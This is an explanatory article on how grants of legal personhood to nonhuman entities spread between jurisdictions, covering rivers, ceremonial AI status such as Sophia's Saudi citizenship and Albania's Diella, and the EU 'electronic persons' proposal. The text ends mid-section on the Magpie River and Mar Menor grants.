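# How One Jurisdiction's Grant of Nonhuman Legal Personhood Spreads or Stalls

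## Legal persons and how a new kind of one can spread

Legal personhood, also called legal personality, is the status of anything that can hold rights or duties in its own name. A legal person can, for example, own land, sign a contract or appear in court as a party. Human beings, companies and states have this status. Sometimes a legislature, a court or a city council gives some degree of personhood to a new kind of thing. New Zealand did so for the Whanganui River in 2017, and several American states have done so for organisations that run partly on blockchain software. Lawmakers in Argentina and Delaware have drafted legislation for companies run by AI.

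Usually one jurisdiction grants legal personhood to a new kind of nonhuman entity before others do. Others may then copy the grant, ignore it, or pass laws to prevent similar grants at home, and a higher authority may cancel it. The outcome depends partly on what the grant contains and who made it, and partly on how legal rules generally spread between governments, which political scientists have studied since the 1960s.

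### What a legal person holds

According to Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), nearly all legal systems recognise two forms of legal person. A natural person is a human being, who has rights simply by being human. A juristic person (also called "artificial" or "juridical") is an entity such as a company, which has only the rights that a law gives it. Most juristic persons are groups of people in some form. The exceptions Chesterman lists include Indian temples, a New Zealand river and Ecuador's whole ecosystem.

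Lawyers disagree about what legal personhood is. Under the traditional definition, which *Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2023) calls the Orthodox View, a legal person is anything that has, or can have, legal rights or duties. This definition is simple but gives odd results. Animal-welfare statutes arguably give animals rights, yet lawyers do not usually class animals as persons. American slaves before the Civil War counted as nonpersons for most purposes but as persons when accused of a crime. In 2014 a New York court rejected a claim on behalf of a chimpanzee because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties, a test that would also exclude human infants.

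Kurki instead proposes the Bundle Theory, in which personhood works rather like ownership. It consists of many separate "incidents", and an entity can have some without the others. The passive incidents include protection of life and liberty, the capacity to own property, immunity from being owned, and standing in court. The active incidents require some agency. They cover making contracts and running one's affairs without a representative, and responsibility for crimes and civil wrongs. A newborn has only the passive incidents, which an adult exercises on its behalf, while a competent adult has both kinds.

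The drawback of the theory is that it draws no sharp line between persons and nonpersons, since no fixed number of incidents makes a person. Kurki concedes this, and other scholars have tried to defend the simpler view, for instance by counting only holders of fundamental rights as persons. The vagueness is tolerable for comparing actual grants, because lawmakers do grant the incidents piecemeal.

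A company has most of the capacities on the list. It can own property, make contracts, sue, be sued and be punished, at least with fines. The usual justification is that this benefits human beings. Following the legal scholar Jessica Berg, Kalantry (2025) explains in *Legal Personhood of Potential People* that investors can pool capital and limit their liability, while anyone the company harms has an entity to sue. Companies' rights vary from place to place. American companies hold some constitutional rights, but Kurki notes that fundamental-rights law in Europe typically does not cover companies.

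A ship has a much smaller bundle of rights and duties. Maritime law allows a legal action *in rem* ("against a thing"), in which a claimant sues the vessel itself and the authorities arrest it. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) attribute this practice to the difficulty of reaching shipowners, who may live abroad or hide behind shell companies. If no owner comes to court and satisfies the claim, the court can order the sale of the ship or its cargo to pay the judgment. The vessel can be sued but has very few other features of a legal person, and it remains someone's property throughout.

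Indian courts treat the deity of a Hindu temple as the owner of the temple's endowment, and a human manager looks after the property and goes to court in the deity's name. The deity's personhood protects assets, whereas the ship's personhood exposes an asset to claims. Leibo and colleagues draw a similar contrast between the ship, which owes obligations to people, and the Whanganui River, which Māori regard as an ancestor and which is mainly owed obligations by people.

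A report that a government has "granted personhood" to a thing is not very informative unless it specifies which legal incidents the grant includes and who may exercise them. Putzer, Lambooy and colleagues (2022), in *Putting the rights of nature on the map*, collected 409 legal initiatives on behalf of nature in 39 countries. Only one gave a natural entity the same rights as a human being, although press reports often say that a river has received them. That one was an Indian court judgment about glaciers, which a later decision overturned. About a third of the initiatives had no provision for how humans would represent the natural entity, and a right to sue is of little use if nobody has the authority to file the papers.

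### Routes to a grant

A jurisdiction can grant legal personhood through a constitution, a statute, a court ruling, a local charter or ordinance, or an executive act. The rights-of-nature movement has tried all of these routes. Kauffman (2024), in *Global Patterns and Trends in Rights of Nature Legal Provisions*, counted 353 initiatives up to August 2023, including failed and pending ones. Of these, 114 were court rulings and 113 were local laws.

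Ecuador was then the only country with rights of nature in its national constitution, which it adopted in 2008. Constitutional text gives judges a basis for rulings, and Ecuadorian courts had issued 58 of those in Kauffman's count. Judges elsewhere have ruled without such text. Colombia's Constitutional Court recognised the Atrato River as a legal person by interpreting existing law, although no Colombian statute gave rights to rivers. More countries have pursued national statutes than any other route. Of the 113 local laws, 91 are American. Kauffman attributes this to partisan gridlock in Congress and the state legislatures, which led campaigners to take ballot measures directly to voters. At least ten Indigenous nations in the United States and Canada have also written rights of nature into their constitutions or tribal law.

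Executive acts need more care, because the same official can issue both binding orders and symbolic statements. The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Codebook* (2026), the manual for the database that Kauffman used, classes decrees with the force of law as legislation. It classes proclamations separately, as mainly ceremonial statements that express support for a value and create no legal obligations. A ceremonial grant therefore adds nothing to the bundle, even if it attracts a lot of attention.

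### Diffusion and independent invention

A second jurisdiction may make a similar grant without being influenced by the first. Two legislatures with the same polluted river or the same technology lobby can reach the same answer separately. In *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, Gilardi (2016) adapts a definition from earlier work under which diffusion occurs only when earlier choices in other jurisdictions systematically affect a government's decision. Diffusion is a process rather than an outcome, so similar laws in neighboring jurisdictions are compatible with it but do not prove it. Gilardi warns that researchers with vague expectations easily mistake independent decisions for diffusion.

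Shared wording is better evidence of spread. Most American local ordinances on the rights of nature are worded almost identically. *Putting the Rights of Nature on the Map* reports that one non-profit, the Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund in Pennsylvania, assisted nearly all of them, which probably explains the similarity. The towns almost certainly did not write the text independently. But this does not quite establish that one town acted because another had, since a travelling advocate might have persuaded each council separately. Stronger evidence would be council minutes that cite the earlier town, or timing that the advocate's schedule cannot explain.

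In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) tracked 602 state laws from the 1950s to 2020. Until about 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law was whether nearby states already had it. Since then, the best predictor has been adoption by states under the same party's control, even after controlling for similarity in voters' opinions. DellaVigna and Kim present these results as descriptive, not causal. Proximity could predict adoption for several reasons, since neighbouring states share problems and tastes as well as information and customers.

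### Four mechanisms

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) is the standard attempt to distinguish these explanations. Shipan and Volden studied antismoking laws covering government buildings, restaurants and young people's access to cigarettes in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. For each year, they estimated the odds that a city without a given law would adopt it, and built a separate measure for each of four mechanisms.

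Learning means adopting a policy because it worked elsewhere. Shipan and Volden could not observe success directly, so they measured the opportunity to learn, using the share of the state's population already living under such a law. A rise of ten percentage points in that share was associated with 49% higher odds of adoption. The proxy is reasonable for smoking bans because later research found them effective and cities rarely repealed them. It would be much weaker for a new kind of legal person with no track record. In that case, better evidence of learning would be that lawmakers wait for results, cite them, and lose interest when they are bad.

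Competition affects a law's spread when the law could move money across a border. Cities feared that smoking restrictions would send smokers to restaurants in the next town, and a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to this risk was associated with a 33% drop in the odds of adoption. In company law, competition usually encourages adoption. A state passes a permissive statute to attract registrations and the fees they bring (charter competition), or to stop its own firms from leaving. Signs of this would include officials talking about revenue, amendments that closely follow a rival's, and applicants from out of state.

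A government that imitates another pays attention to that government and hardly any to the policy. Shipan and Volden compare this to jumping off a garage roof because your older brother did. They found that a city whose nearest larger neighbour had a smoking law was three times as likely to pass its own in any given year. Imitation should also happen fast or not at all, and when they lagged their measures by two years, the imitation effect fell by almost half, while the learning and competition effects fell much less. Gilardi, who calls the mechanism emulation, suggests looking at debates as well as votes, because supporters of a strange idea have to justify it early on, and the burden shifts to its opponents once the idea is respectable.

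Coercion is pressure from a government with power over the adopter. The clearest evidence of it is a command, condition or threat that comes before the change. Coercion can push a policy forward, as when the federal government threatened to withhold highway money from states that would not raise the drinking age. It can also stop a policy, as when many state legislatures, encouraged by the tobacco industry, barred cities from making their own smoking rules. These preemption laws cut the odds of a local law by 94%, by far the largest effect in the study. When North Carolina gave localities three months before its ban on local rules took effect, they passed 89 new regulations, compared with 16 in all the years before.

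These figures come from models that test one mechanism at a time. When Shipan and Volden put all four into a single model, the imitation coefficient shrank to less than half its size, mostly because cities had been learning from their big neighbours as well as copying them. The learning coefficient fell by about a fifth and the competition coefficient by about a quarter, while the coercion coefficient barely changed. Any claim that one place "imitated" another therefore needs more evidence than a sequence of adoption dates. Geographic proximity is not enough either, because researchers have used it to measure different mechanisms. Gilardi cites a review of over 100 diffusion studies in which it served as a measure of learning ten times, of emulation eleven times and of competition three times.

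### First movers, large and small

The first mover is the jurisdiction that makes a grant before others do. It can be hard to identify. Writers often credit Tamaqua Borough, Pennsylvania, with the world's first rights-of-nature law, in 2006, but Kauffman points out that the Navajo Nation had put similar rights into its code in 2002. The earliest adopter may also not be the one that others follow. The evidence on who tends to go first is mixed. In the smoking study larger cities led, but DellaVigna and Kim found no sign that states with more resources introduce more new laws.

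A jurisdiction is "small" here if it acts alone and cannot bind others, whatever its population, so Argentina is small in the same sense as a Pennsylvania borough. The two differ in whether a higher government has authority over them. A sovereign state can reverse its own grant, and its courts can strike the grant down, but no higher legislature can cancel it. A city has only the powers that its state allows. Provinces and the states of a federation fall in between, with authority of their own under a national constitution.

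Kauffman found twelve cases in which courts had overturned a rights-of-nature measure. Ten were in the United States, where most such measures are local ordinances, and no American court had upheld one against the argument that state or federal law preempted it. A large population is not much protection for a city either, since the effect of state preemption in Shipan and Volden's data did not vary detectably with city population.

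### Legal persons that stay put and legal persons that move

If a country makes a river a legal person, the change mostly affects people who live on its banks, fish in it or want to build on it. The legal status of rivers elsewhere doesn't change unless their own governments copy the idea. But founders can register a company in one place and do business in another, so someone in a country that never debated a new form of company, or that rejected it, may receive an invoice from one. Courts there then have to decide whether the company legally exists under their own law. Chesterman expects that if one state gave AI systems some kind of personality, other states would probably recognise it.

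Some cases involve more than one country. Sandra, an orangutan in an Argentine zoo, won recognition as a subject of rights and then moved to a sanctuary in the United States. Ships move constantly, which makes claims harder to enforce, so courts have long used the action *in rem* to seize a vessel while it is in port, wherever its owner lives. If a company is registered in one country and holds its assets in another, a claimant may have nothing comparable to seize.

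## Ceremonial status and abandoned proposals for robots

A grant of legal personhood has practical effect if the new "person" acquires a right or duty, someone can act on its behalf, and a court would enforce the result. India's temple deities clearly meet all three conditions. The rights-of-nature measures that name no representative meet only some of them, but a judge could still appoint one, so these measures are better described as badly drafted than as ceremonial. A grant is ceremonial if nobody can name any right or duty it creates, because there is then nothing for a representative to act on or a court to enforce.

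Saudi Arabia, a Tokyo ward and Albania have each given an AI system an official-sounding status. All three grants fail this test, although Albania's involved a real legal instrument. The European Parliament, Estonia and Malta discussed a more substantial status for robots or software but dropped the idea.

### A robot citizen and a chatbot resident

At an investment conference in Riyadh on 25 October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot built by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. According to the Oman Observer's *Saudi first to grant a robot citizenship* (2017), the journalist moderating a panel introduced the news on stage with the words "We have a little announcement", and the robot replied that it was honoured. The government's Center for International Communication also announced the citizenship on Twitter, according to CGTN's *In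 a first, Sophia the humanoid robot gets Saudi citizenship* (2017).

No decree or change to the nationality law seems to have backed the announcement. Dezeen (2017), a design magazine, noted that nobody at the event had discussed the details and that it was unclear whether Sophia would have the same rights as human citizens. Weeportal (2017), summarising the newspaper Al Diyar, reported a tweet in which Saud Qahtani, an adviser at the Royal Court, called the nationality and passport a symbolic gesture to present Neom, the kingdom's planned $500 billion megacity.

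Taken literally, citizenship would have been a major grant, because it presupposes personhood, including immunity from being owned. But Hanson Robotics continued to own Sophia and take it to events. If a visitor had smashed the robot, only the company would have had a claim, for damage to its property.

Ten days later, on 4 November, Shibuya Ward in central Tokyo gave a "special residence certificate" to Shibuya Mirai, a chatbot with the persona of a seven-year-old boy. Mirai has no physical form and texts with people on the LINE app. According to *AI 'boy' granted residency in central Tokyo* (2017), the ward wanted to make local government more familiar to residents so that officials would hear more of their opinions. Microsoft, which built the bot with the ward, adds in *AI in Japan* (2017) that it was meant to help the ward's 224,000 residents use local services.

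Dawn described Mirai as the first bot in Japan with a place on a real local registry, but the word "special" on the certificate distinguished it from an ordinary residence record. Ordinary records rest on a national statute, and authorities use them for purposes such as electoral rolls and public health insurance. A ward has no power to extend those entitlements to a chatbot. Mirai was supposedly in the first grade, but the certificate didn't provide the school place or legal guardian that a real resident of that age would have.

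The dates are the only evidence that Tokyo copied Riyadh, although the World Economic Forum's *This AI has officially been granted residence* (2017) presented the two as pioneers of the same trend. Tokyo's Shibuya ward acted ten days after Riyadh, which is very little time to conceive of such a scheme, and Microsoft describes the bot as part of a 20-year plan for the neighbourhood. If Shibuya was imitating anybody, it was probably other Japanese local governments. They had been giving novelty residence certificates to animals and cartoon characters for years, and a ward in Yokohama gave one to a wild seal in 2003.

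### Albania's virtual minister

Diella, whose name means "sun", began as a digital assistant on e-Albania, the Albanian government's online portal. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) recounts that Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it in September 2025 as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Unlike the Saudi announcement, this one was backed by presidential decrees. On 12 September, President Bajram Begaj issued a decree appointing Rama, and Article 2 made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. A second decree, on 15 September, appointed the cabinet and included another clause on the virtual minister.

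Diella was not among the cabinet's 16 members. DW points out that the constitution requires every member to be a natural person. According to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*, the president's office told journalists that Article 2 of the decree assigned a specific function to the prime minister. The decree therefore gave a duty to Rama, not Diella. When reporters asked about the constitution, Begaj avoided describing Diella's role as a ministerial post, Courthouse News reported.

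On 18 September, the new parliament met to hear the government's programme, and Rama gave Diella the floor during his own speaking time. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* quotes him as saying that the decree had made Diella part of his responsibilities. A video avatar in folk costume then told lawmakers, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members walked out.

In February 2026, the actor Anila Bisha sued Albania's Council of Ministers and other state bodies in the Administrative Court in Tirana, alleging that the state had used her face and voice for Diella's avatar without permission. The headline of Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) names Diella as the defendant, but Diella has no assets to pay damages with and cannot be a party to a lawsuit.

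Thirty-nine lawmakers from the opposition Democratic Party had meanwhile asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the clauses in both decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in law. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. Its statement, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) printed in full, goes through three possible grounds for reviewing the decrees and finds that none applies:

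- The court can review normative acts, meaning acts that lay down general rules. These clauses had a legal effect only on the prime minister, and created no new powers or structures.
- It can settle disputes between branches of government, but the lawmakers were not a party to any such dispute and had not been directly harmed by one.
- It can check whether a constitutional official is eligible for office. Whatever the wording of the decrees, Diella was not an official.

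The court's full reasoning followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court as holding that the virtual minister is an AI program without legal capacity, and so has no rights of its own that would make it an independent subject in civil or administrative dealings. The judges also found that Diella was not a ministry, which in Albania is a juristic person, because it lacked a ministry's organisational structure, separate assets and independent legal responsibility. Two judges dissented and would have repealed the clauses as unconstitutional.

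The decrees therefore survived because they had not made Diella a minister or given it any powers. If the court had found that Diella was a minister, the appointment would have been open to review under the eligibility rules and would almost certainly have failed. The court added, as a more general principle, that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers.

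Rama was still presenting the project as a world first at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, although Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he called it an AI "instrument", which is also how the court saw it. The same month, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging. No other government appears to have appointed an AI minister in response. The United Arab Emirates planned to make an AI system an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026, but it announced this in June 2025, before Rama's announcement.

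### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

The European Parliament's proposal was older than any of these gestures and much more serious. On 16 February 2017, Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of compensating people injured by robots, including compulsory insurance and compensation funds. The last option was to create, in the long run, a special legal status that would make at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

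This was a request to study an option. The European Parliament cannot normally propose EU legislation itself and has to ask the Commission to do so. If enacted, the option would have passed the test for a real grant, because it centred on a definite duty to pay compensation, which national courts could have enforced. The legal status would have been narrow, closer to that of a ship that a claimant can sue than to that of a human citizen.

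The difficulty is how an electronic person would pay compensation. A court can sell an arrested ship, which may be worth millions, but a delivery robot that has injured somebody is worth very little. An electronic person would therefore need a fund or an insurance policy, and a human being or company would have to pay for it. A legislature could simply require the insurance without granting the robot personhood, and the resolution's other options did roughly that.

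Critics also feared that legal personhood for robots would protect manufacturers. In May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, an official advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, opposed any legal status for robots because of the moral hazard. Liability gives manufacturers a reason to be careful, and the committee thought they might lose that reason if the liability moved to the robot. Limited liability for companies has the same drawback, but legislators accept it because it helps investors pool capital, and a robot's manufacturer already has a company for that purpose.

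In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics published an open letter urging the Commission to reject the idea. They disputed the premise that nobody could prove liability for damage by self-learning robots, and thought the proposal overrated what robots could do. They also objected to each available legal model. Status modelled on a natural person's would give a robot human rights, such as the rights to dignity and pay. The company and trust models would not work either, because humans direct companies and a trust ultimately needs a human trustee.

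The argument about companies is weaker than the others. Electronic persons could have had human representatives too, as temple deities do, and the resolution did not propose to give robots human rights. The letter's point about liability prevailed. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes, since existing persons could and should answer for the harm. It added that electronic persons with their own funds would in effect cap liability, and that claimants would then try to pursue the people behind them.

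Parliament changed its position on 20 October 2020. In a resolution on civil liability for AI, it said that giving AI systems legal personality was unnecessary because harm from such a system nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with it. In a resolution on intellectual property the same day, it called legal personality for AI inappropriate because of the effect on incentives for human creators.

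Existing law was not clearly good enough. Parliament wanted new liability rules for the operators of high-risk AI, and the Commission proposed a weaker directive on AI liability in 2022, then withdrew it in 2025. The EU did revise its product liability rules in 2024 to cover software. The institutions agreed that any gap should be filled by making claims against people and companies easier. That approach depends on claimants finding a responsible person, which is harder if an AI agent runs on rented servers for an anonymous operator.

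The proposal also had very few supporters. Injured people wanted a defendant who could pay damages. When a draft appeared in 2016, Patrick Schwarzkopf of the VDMA, a German engineering trade association, said that electronic persons would be bureaucratic and would hold back robotics, even though the status could have shielded manufacturers from liability. Hardly anyone in Brussels argued for robots for their own sake, as campaigners have for rivers.

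### Estonia and Malta

Estonia reached much the same conclusion. After it allowed tests of self-driving cars on public roads in 2017, officials began to ask who would be responsible for an algorithm's decisions. One idea was a "robot-agent", with a status between a separate legal person and a piece of property. The press called the project the "kratt law", after a creature in Estonian folklore. A kratt's owner assembles it from household objects, brings it to life to do chores, and has to deal with the consequences.

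A government task force reported in May 2019 that AI required no fundamental change to Estonia's legal system. It said that an algorithm's actions could be attributed to the person or public body using it, and that smaller amendments would deal with particular obstacles. Estonia went ahead with AI in public services without creating a new legal status for it, so the lack of one was evidently not much of a barrier.

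Malta did pass a law, the Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services Act of 2018, which covers systems such as blockchain platforms and smart contracts (programs that carry out agreements automatically). The Maltese lawyer Max Ganado and several co-authors argued that such systems should be able to acquire legal personality, so that they could hold assets and answer claims. The Act instead lets developers volunteer a system for certification by a new public authority, and people remain answerable for it. Certification gave developers official recognition of a system's quality, which was probably most of what they wanted from the state.

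Malta came closer than any other country to following Saudi Arabia. In late 2018 its government said it would explore a citizenship test for robots with SingularityNET, a company led by Ben Goertzel, who had worked at Hanson Robotics on Sophia, the robot granted Saudi citizenship. His connection to both cases is better evidence of influence than their timing alone. But Malta's 2019 national AI strategy concentrated on investment, skills and certification, and robot citizenship never became law.

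### Whether ceremonies lead to law

The chronology gives supporters of AI rights little reason to hope that a ceremonial grant will make a strange idea familiar and reduce resistance to a real grant later. When Sophia received citizenship, the European Parliament had made its request eight months earlier, and Estonian officials were already discussing their robot-agent. The later drafts in Argentina and Delaware concern companies, which have been governed by law for centuries, and owe little to robot citizenship. Only Malta's citizenship test plausibly grew out of a ceremony, and it produced nothing.

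The opposite claim, that ceremonies only provoke opposition, has slightly more support. The 2018 open letter said that "a few recent sensational press announcements" had distorted how people saw robots. It did not name Sophia, but the robot's citizenship, granted only a few months earlier, fits the description. Still, the signatories objected mainly to the liability proposal, and would have done so anyway.

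The Diella case is the clearest example of a backlash. A publicity exercise led to litigation, in which a constitutional court ruled that an AI program has no legal capacity. The court relied on this finding to explain why it could not review Diella's appointment. However, much of the hostility was ordinary party politics. The opposition was disputing the May election, and its court complaint concerned the powers of the president and prime minister. The ruling also concerns only existing law and leaves open whether the Albanian parliament could create an AI legal person by statute.

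Outside Albania, opposition to AI personhood has spread without a ceremonial grant of status to provoke it. In 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states, including Saudi Arabia, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI that advises governments not to give AI systems legal personality. The recommendation is not binding, but some American states have since passed laws banning AI personhood.

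## How legal personhood for rivers was copied

Legal rights for rivers and other parts of nature have spread much further than official titles for robots, and the people involved left good records of how it happened. Judges cited foreign laws, legislators named the constitutions they were copying, and one American non-profit advised both a Pennsylvania borough and Ecuador's constitutional assembly. Some of the best-known grants nevertheless owe very little to one another. The main ones came in this order:

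| Date | Place and instrument | Holder of the rights | Who may act for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Tamaqua Borough, Pennsylvania: ordinance | Ecosystems within the borough | The borough or any resident |
| 2008 | Ecuador: constitution | Nature as a whole | Anyone |
| 2014 | New Zealand: Te Urewera Act | A forest, formerly a national park | A board |
| November 2016 | Colombia: Constitutional Court ruling T-622 | Atrato River and its basin | Guardians from the government and river communities |
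| March 2017 | New Zealand: Te Awa Tupua Act | Whanganui River | Two guardians, one Māori and one Crown appointee |
| March 2017 | Uttarakhand, India: High Court ruling | Ganges and Yamuna rivers | Three officials |
| 2019 | Bangladesh: High Court ruling | The Turag and all other rivers | The national river commission |
| 2021 | Quebec, Canada: two matching local resolutions | Magpie River | Guardians |
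| 2022 | Spain: Law 19/2022 | Mar Menor lagoon and its basin | Official guardians, but anyone may sue |

### From Pennsylvania to Ecuador

The theory is older than any of these grants. In 1972 the American law professor Christopher Stone argued that natural objects should have standing, the right to bring a case to court. Environmental groups often lost cases because they could not show that the damage had injured them. If a forest were a party to the case, represented by a person, the court could consider the injury to the forest.

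Tamaqua used this idea against companies that wanted to dispose of toxic sludge in the borough. The council could not stop a company that had filed the right paperwork. *Understanding the Rights of Nature* (Tănăsescu, 2022) describes how the Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund (CELDF), the non-profit behind nearly all the American ordinances, helped the council respond. Ordinance 612 made it unlawful for a corporation to interfere with the "existence and flourishing" of ecosystems. It also declared ecosystems to be "persons" for the purpose of enforcing their civil rights, and allowed any resident to represent them.

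Two years later CELDF was advising on Ecuador's new constitution. The president of the assembly writing it, the economist Alberto Acosta, wanted it to include rights for nature, and the co-founder of the environmental group Fundación Pachamama introduced him to CELDF. The legal scholar Farith Simon claims that CELDF drafted the articles. Tănăsescu is more cautious about who wrote them, but attributes the similarities between the American and Ecuadorian texts to "the direct influence of the same people" and the same intellectual sources.

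Article 71 of Ecuador's constitution lets any person, community, people or nation demand that the authorities enforce nature's rights. Tamaqua had to specify who could sue because a borough ordinance ranks so low in the legal order. Tănăsescu argues that a constitution doesn't need such a clause, since anything with constitutional rights has standing automatically, so the clause looks like it was copied from the ordinances. It still had a practical effect, because it let people with no connection to the place sue, including foreigners. According to Tănăsescu's 2017 article *When a river is a person*, an American couple with riverside property brought the first successful case, on behalf of the Vilcabamba River in 2011.

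Acosta has said that he did not know the earlier literature, but researchers report that he knew Stone's work and a 1988 book on rights for nature by the Swiss jurist Jörg Leimbacher. What Acosta had read is hard to establish, but his contact with CELDF during the drafting is well documented.

The assembly also added provisions that no borough had included. Article 71 also calls nature Pachamama, after the Andean deity. Article 72 gives nature a right to restoration, separate from any compensation owed to people who depend on it. CELDF later used Andean ideas in its campaigns in the United States and elsewhere, so the borrowing went in both directions.

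In December 2010, Bolivia followed Ecuador with a Law of the Rights of Mother Earth. Bolivian legislators were imitating a neighbour with similar Indigenous traditions, and some of the same advocates were active in both countries. The legislators could not have been learning from results, because nobody had yet won a case under Ecuador's provisions.

### New Zealand's separate route

New Zealand's grants came out of negotiations over Māori land. In the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, the British Crown promised Māori that they would keep their lands, and in recent decades the government has negotiated settlements for breaches of that promise. One claim concerned Te Urewera, the forested homeland of the Tūhoe people and a national park since 1954. Tūhoe wanted the land back, but the government refused to give them ownership of a national park. Under the 2014 compromise, the land in effect owns itself.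 Neither the Crown nor Tūhoe holds the title, and a board with members from both sides acts in Te Urewera's name.

The dispute over the Whanganui River was even older. The Whanganui tribes had petitioned parliament about it since the 1870s and went to court in 1938. English common law, which the settlers had brought, worked against them because it does not treat a river as one thing. Whoever owns a bank is presumed to own the bed up to the middle of the river, and nobody owns the flowing water. In 1962 the Court of Appeal held that Māori who had sold land on the banks had given up the riverbed too. This made no sense to the tribes, for whom the river was an ancestor and could not be divided into bed, banks and water.

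Section 12 of the 2017 Act describes Te Awa Tupua, the river's name as a legal person, as "an indivisible and living whole" that runs from the mountains to the sea and includes metaphysical as well as physical elements. Section 14 makes it a legal person with "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". The Te Urewera Act had used the same phrase three years earlier.

This grant was narrower than it sounds. The river received the Crown's share of the bed but not the water, and existing private rights were unaffected. The Act also lists no specific entitlements for the river, such as a minimum flow or a degree of cleanliness. *When a river is a person* points out that the guardians could in theory argue for changing the river's course if its long-term survival required it. Ecuador's constitution, by contrast, gives nature specific rights, which anyone can enforce.

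There is little sign that New Zealand's negotiators were copying Ecuador. They were trying to settle a dispute over ownership, and the resulting text looks nothing like Ecuador's. The two countries probably drew separately on the same argument, made by the American scholar Stone. *The making of rights of nature* (Soliev, Pirscher and Schreiber, 2025) reviews research on Tamaqua, Ecuador, Te Urewera, the Whanganui and the Ganges, and traces the legal concept in all five to Western scholars, mainly Stone. That overstates their influence on the Ganges case but is plausible for New Zealand, where legal scholars had suggested in 2010 that Stone's idea could express Māori relationships with rivers.

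### Courts that cited other countries

Colombia's Constitutional Court drew on both models in a case about the Atrato River, which flows through Chocó, a poor region where illegal gold miners had contaminated the water with mercury. A non-profit sued the government on behalf of Afro-Colombian and Indigenous communities, arguing that the pollution had violated their fundamental rights. The court agreed, and also recognised the river as a holder of rights to protection, conservation, maintenance and restoration. The judges cited Ecuador and Bolivia as precedents for rights of nature, and the Whanganui for the idea of river guardians.

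Ruling T-622 is the best evidence of borrowing in the sequence, because the court named its sources and said what it took from each. But the judges can hardly have been learning from experience with guardians, because the ruling is dated four months before the Whanganui Act, when the guardian model they adopted had no results yet.

The Colombian court also changed the justification. It relied on "biocultural rights", which allow communities to manage the ecosystems on which their culture depends. It did not invoke Andean religion, and it had no broken treaty to repair. Colombia's 1991 constitution already protected cultural minorities, so the court could ground the foreign idea in domestic law. Ecuador's Constitutional Court later drew in turn on Colombian rulings about cultural diversity in its own cases on nature.

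The Ganges case began as a local dispute, although the timing of the ruling makes it look like another copy. The High Court of Uttarakhand issued the ruling on 20 March 2017, within a week of the New Zealand parliament's vote on the Whanganui bill. The case had started in 2014, when a resident, Mohammed Salim, complained about illegal building beside a canal, and it grew to include the authorities' failure to set up a board to manage the Ganges. The parties had not asked the court to make the river a legal person. The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor cites the ruling as a case in which only the judges raised such ideas.

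The judges drew on Indian law, starting with the legal personhood of Hindu temple idols, which India's Supreme Court had already extended to the Sikh scripture, the Guru Granth Sahib. Hindus worship the Ganges and the Yamuna as goddesses, so the High Court reasoned that it could make the rivers legal persons to protect the faith of society. Indian law treats an idol as a permanent minor who needs an adult to act for it. The court therefore placed three officials *in loco parentis*, in the position of parents to the rivers.

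Ten days later the same court extended the status to the glaciers that feed the two rivers, along with other natural features. In this second ruling the judges did use foreign law, quoting the Te Urewera Act at length and following New Zealand in appointing guardians. But they had already reached their main conclusion on Indian grounds, and they used the New Zealand statute mostly to show that another country had taken a similar step. The Supreme Court stayed the Ganges ruling that July.

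In 2019, in a case about illegal building along the Turag, near Dhaka, Bangladesh's High Court recognised the rights of every river in the country. *Rights of Rivers*, a 2020 survey by the Vance Center, Earth Law Center and International Rivers, lists Bangladesh with New Zealand, Colombia and Uganda as countries that have "cited one another's decisions and analysis". The citations can't all have been mutual, since New Zealand passed both of its Acts before the Bangladeshi ruling. The survey is better evidence that later adopters cited earlier ones.

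Some legislators have been as open about their sources as the judges. An Argentine bill of 2015 cited Ecuador's constitution and Bolivian legislation as inspiration. Panama's national law of 2022 cites Ecuador, Bolivia and the Colombian Constitutional Court.

McEntee (2025), in *Revisiting Legal Pluralism*, studies how courts in countries with colonial pasts spread "innovative legal hybrids", which combine conflicting legal traditions and can be inspired by solutions from elsewhere. Colombia fits this description well, but in Uttarakhand the hybrid was mostly domestic, because Indian judges had been combining English law with Hindu practice since colonial times.

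### The Magpie and the Mar Menor

By 2021, anyone drafting a new grant had several models to choose from. The Magpie River, or Muteshekau Shipu in the Innu language, gained legal personhood through matching resolutions by the Innu Council of Ekuanitshit and the surrounding regional municipality. The International Observatory on the Rights of Nature, a Montreal non-profit, helped draft both. The Observatory lists the Atrato ruling, New Zealand's laws and the resolutions of several Native American nations among its influences.

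The resolutions mix the two models. They grant legal personality and provide for guardians, as in New Zealand, and they list nine rights, including the right to flow, in the style of the Americas. The second edition of *Putting the Rights of Nature on the Map* treats the repeated use of phrases such as "right to flow" and "right to exist" as a sign of how much influence the early texts still have.

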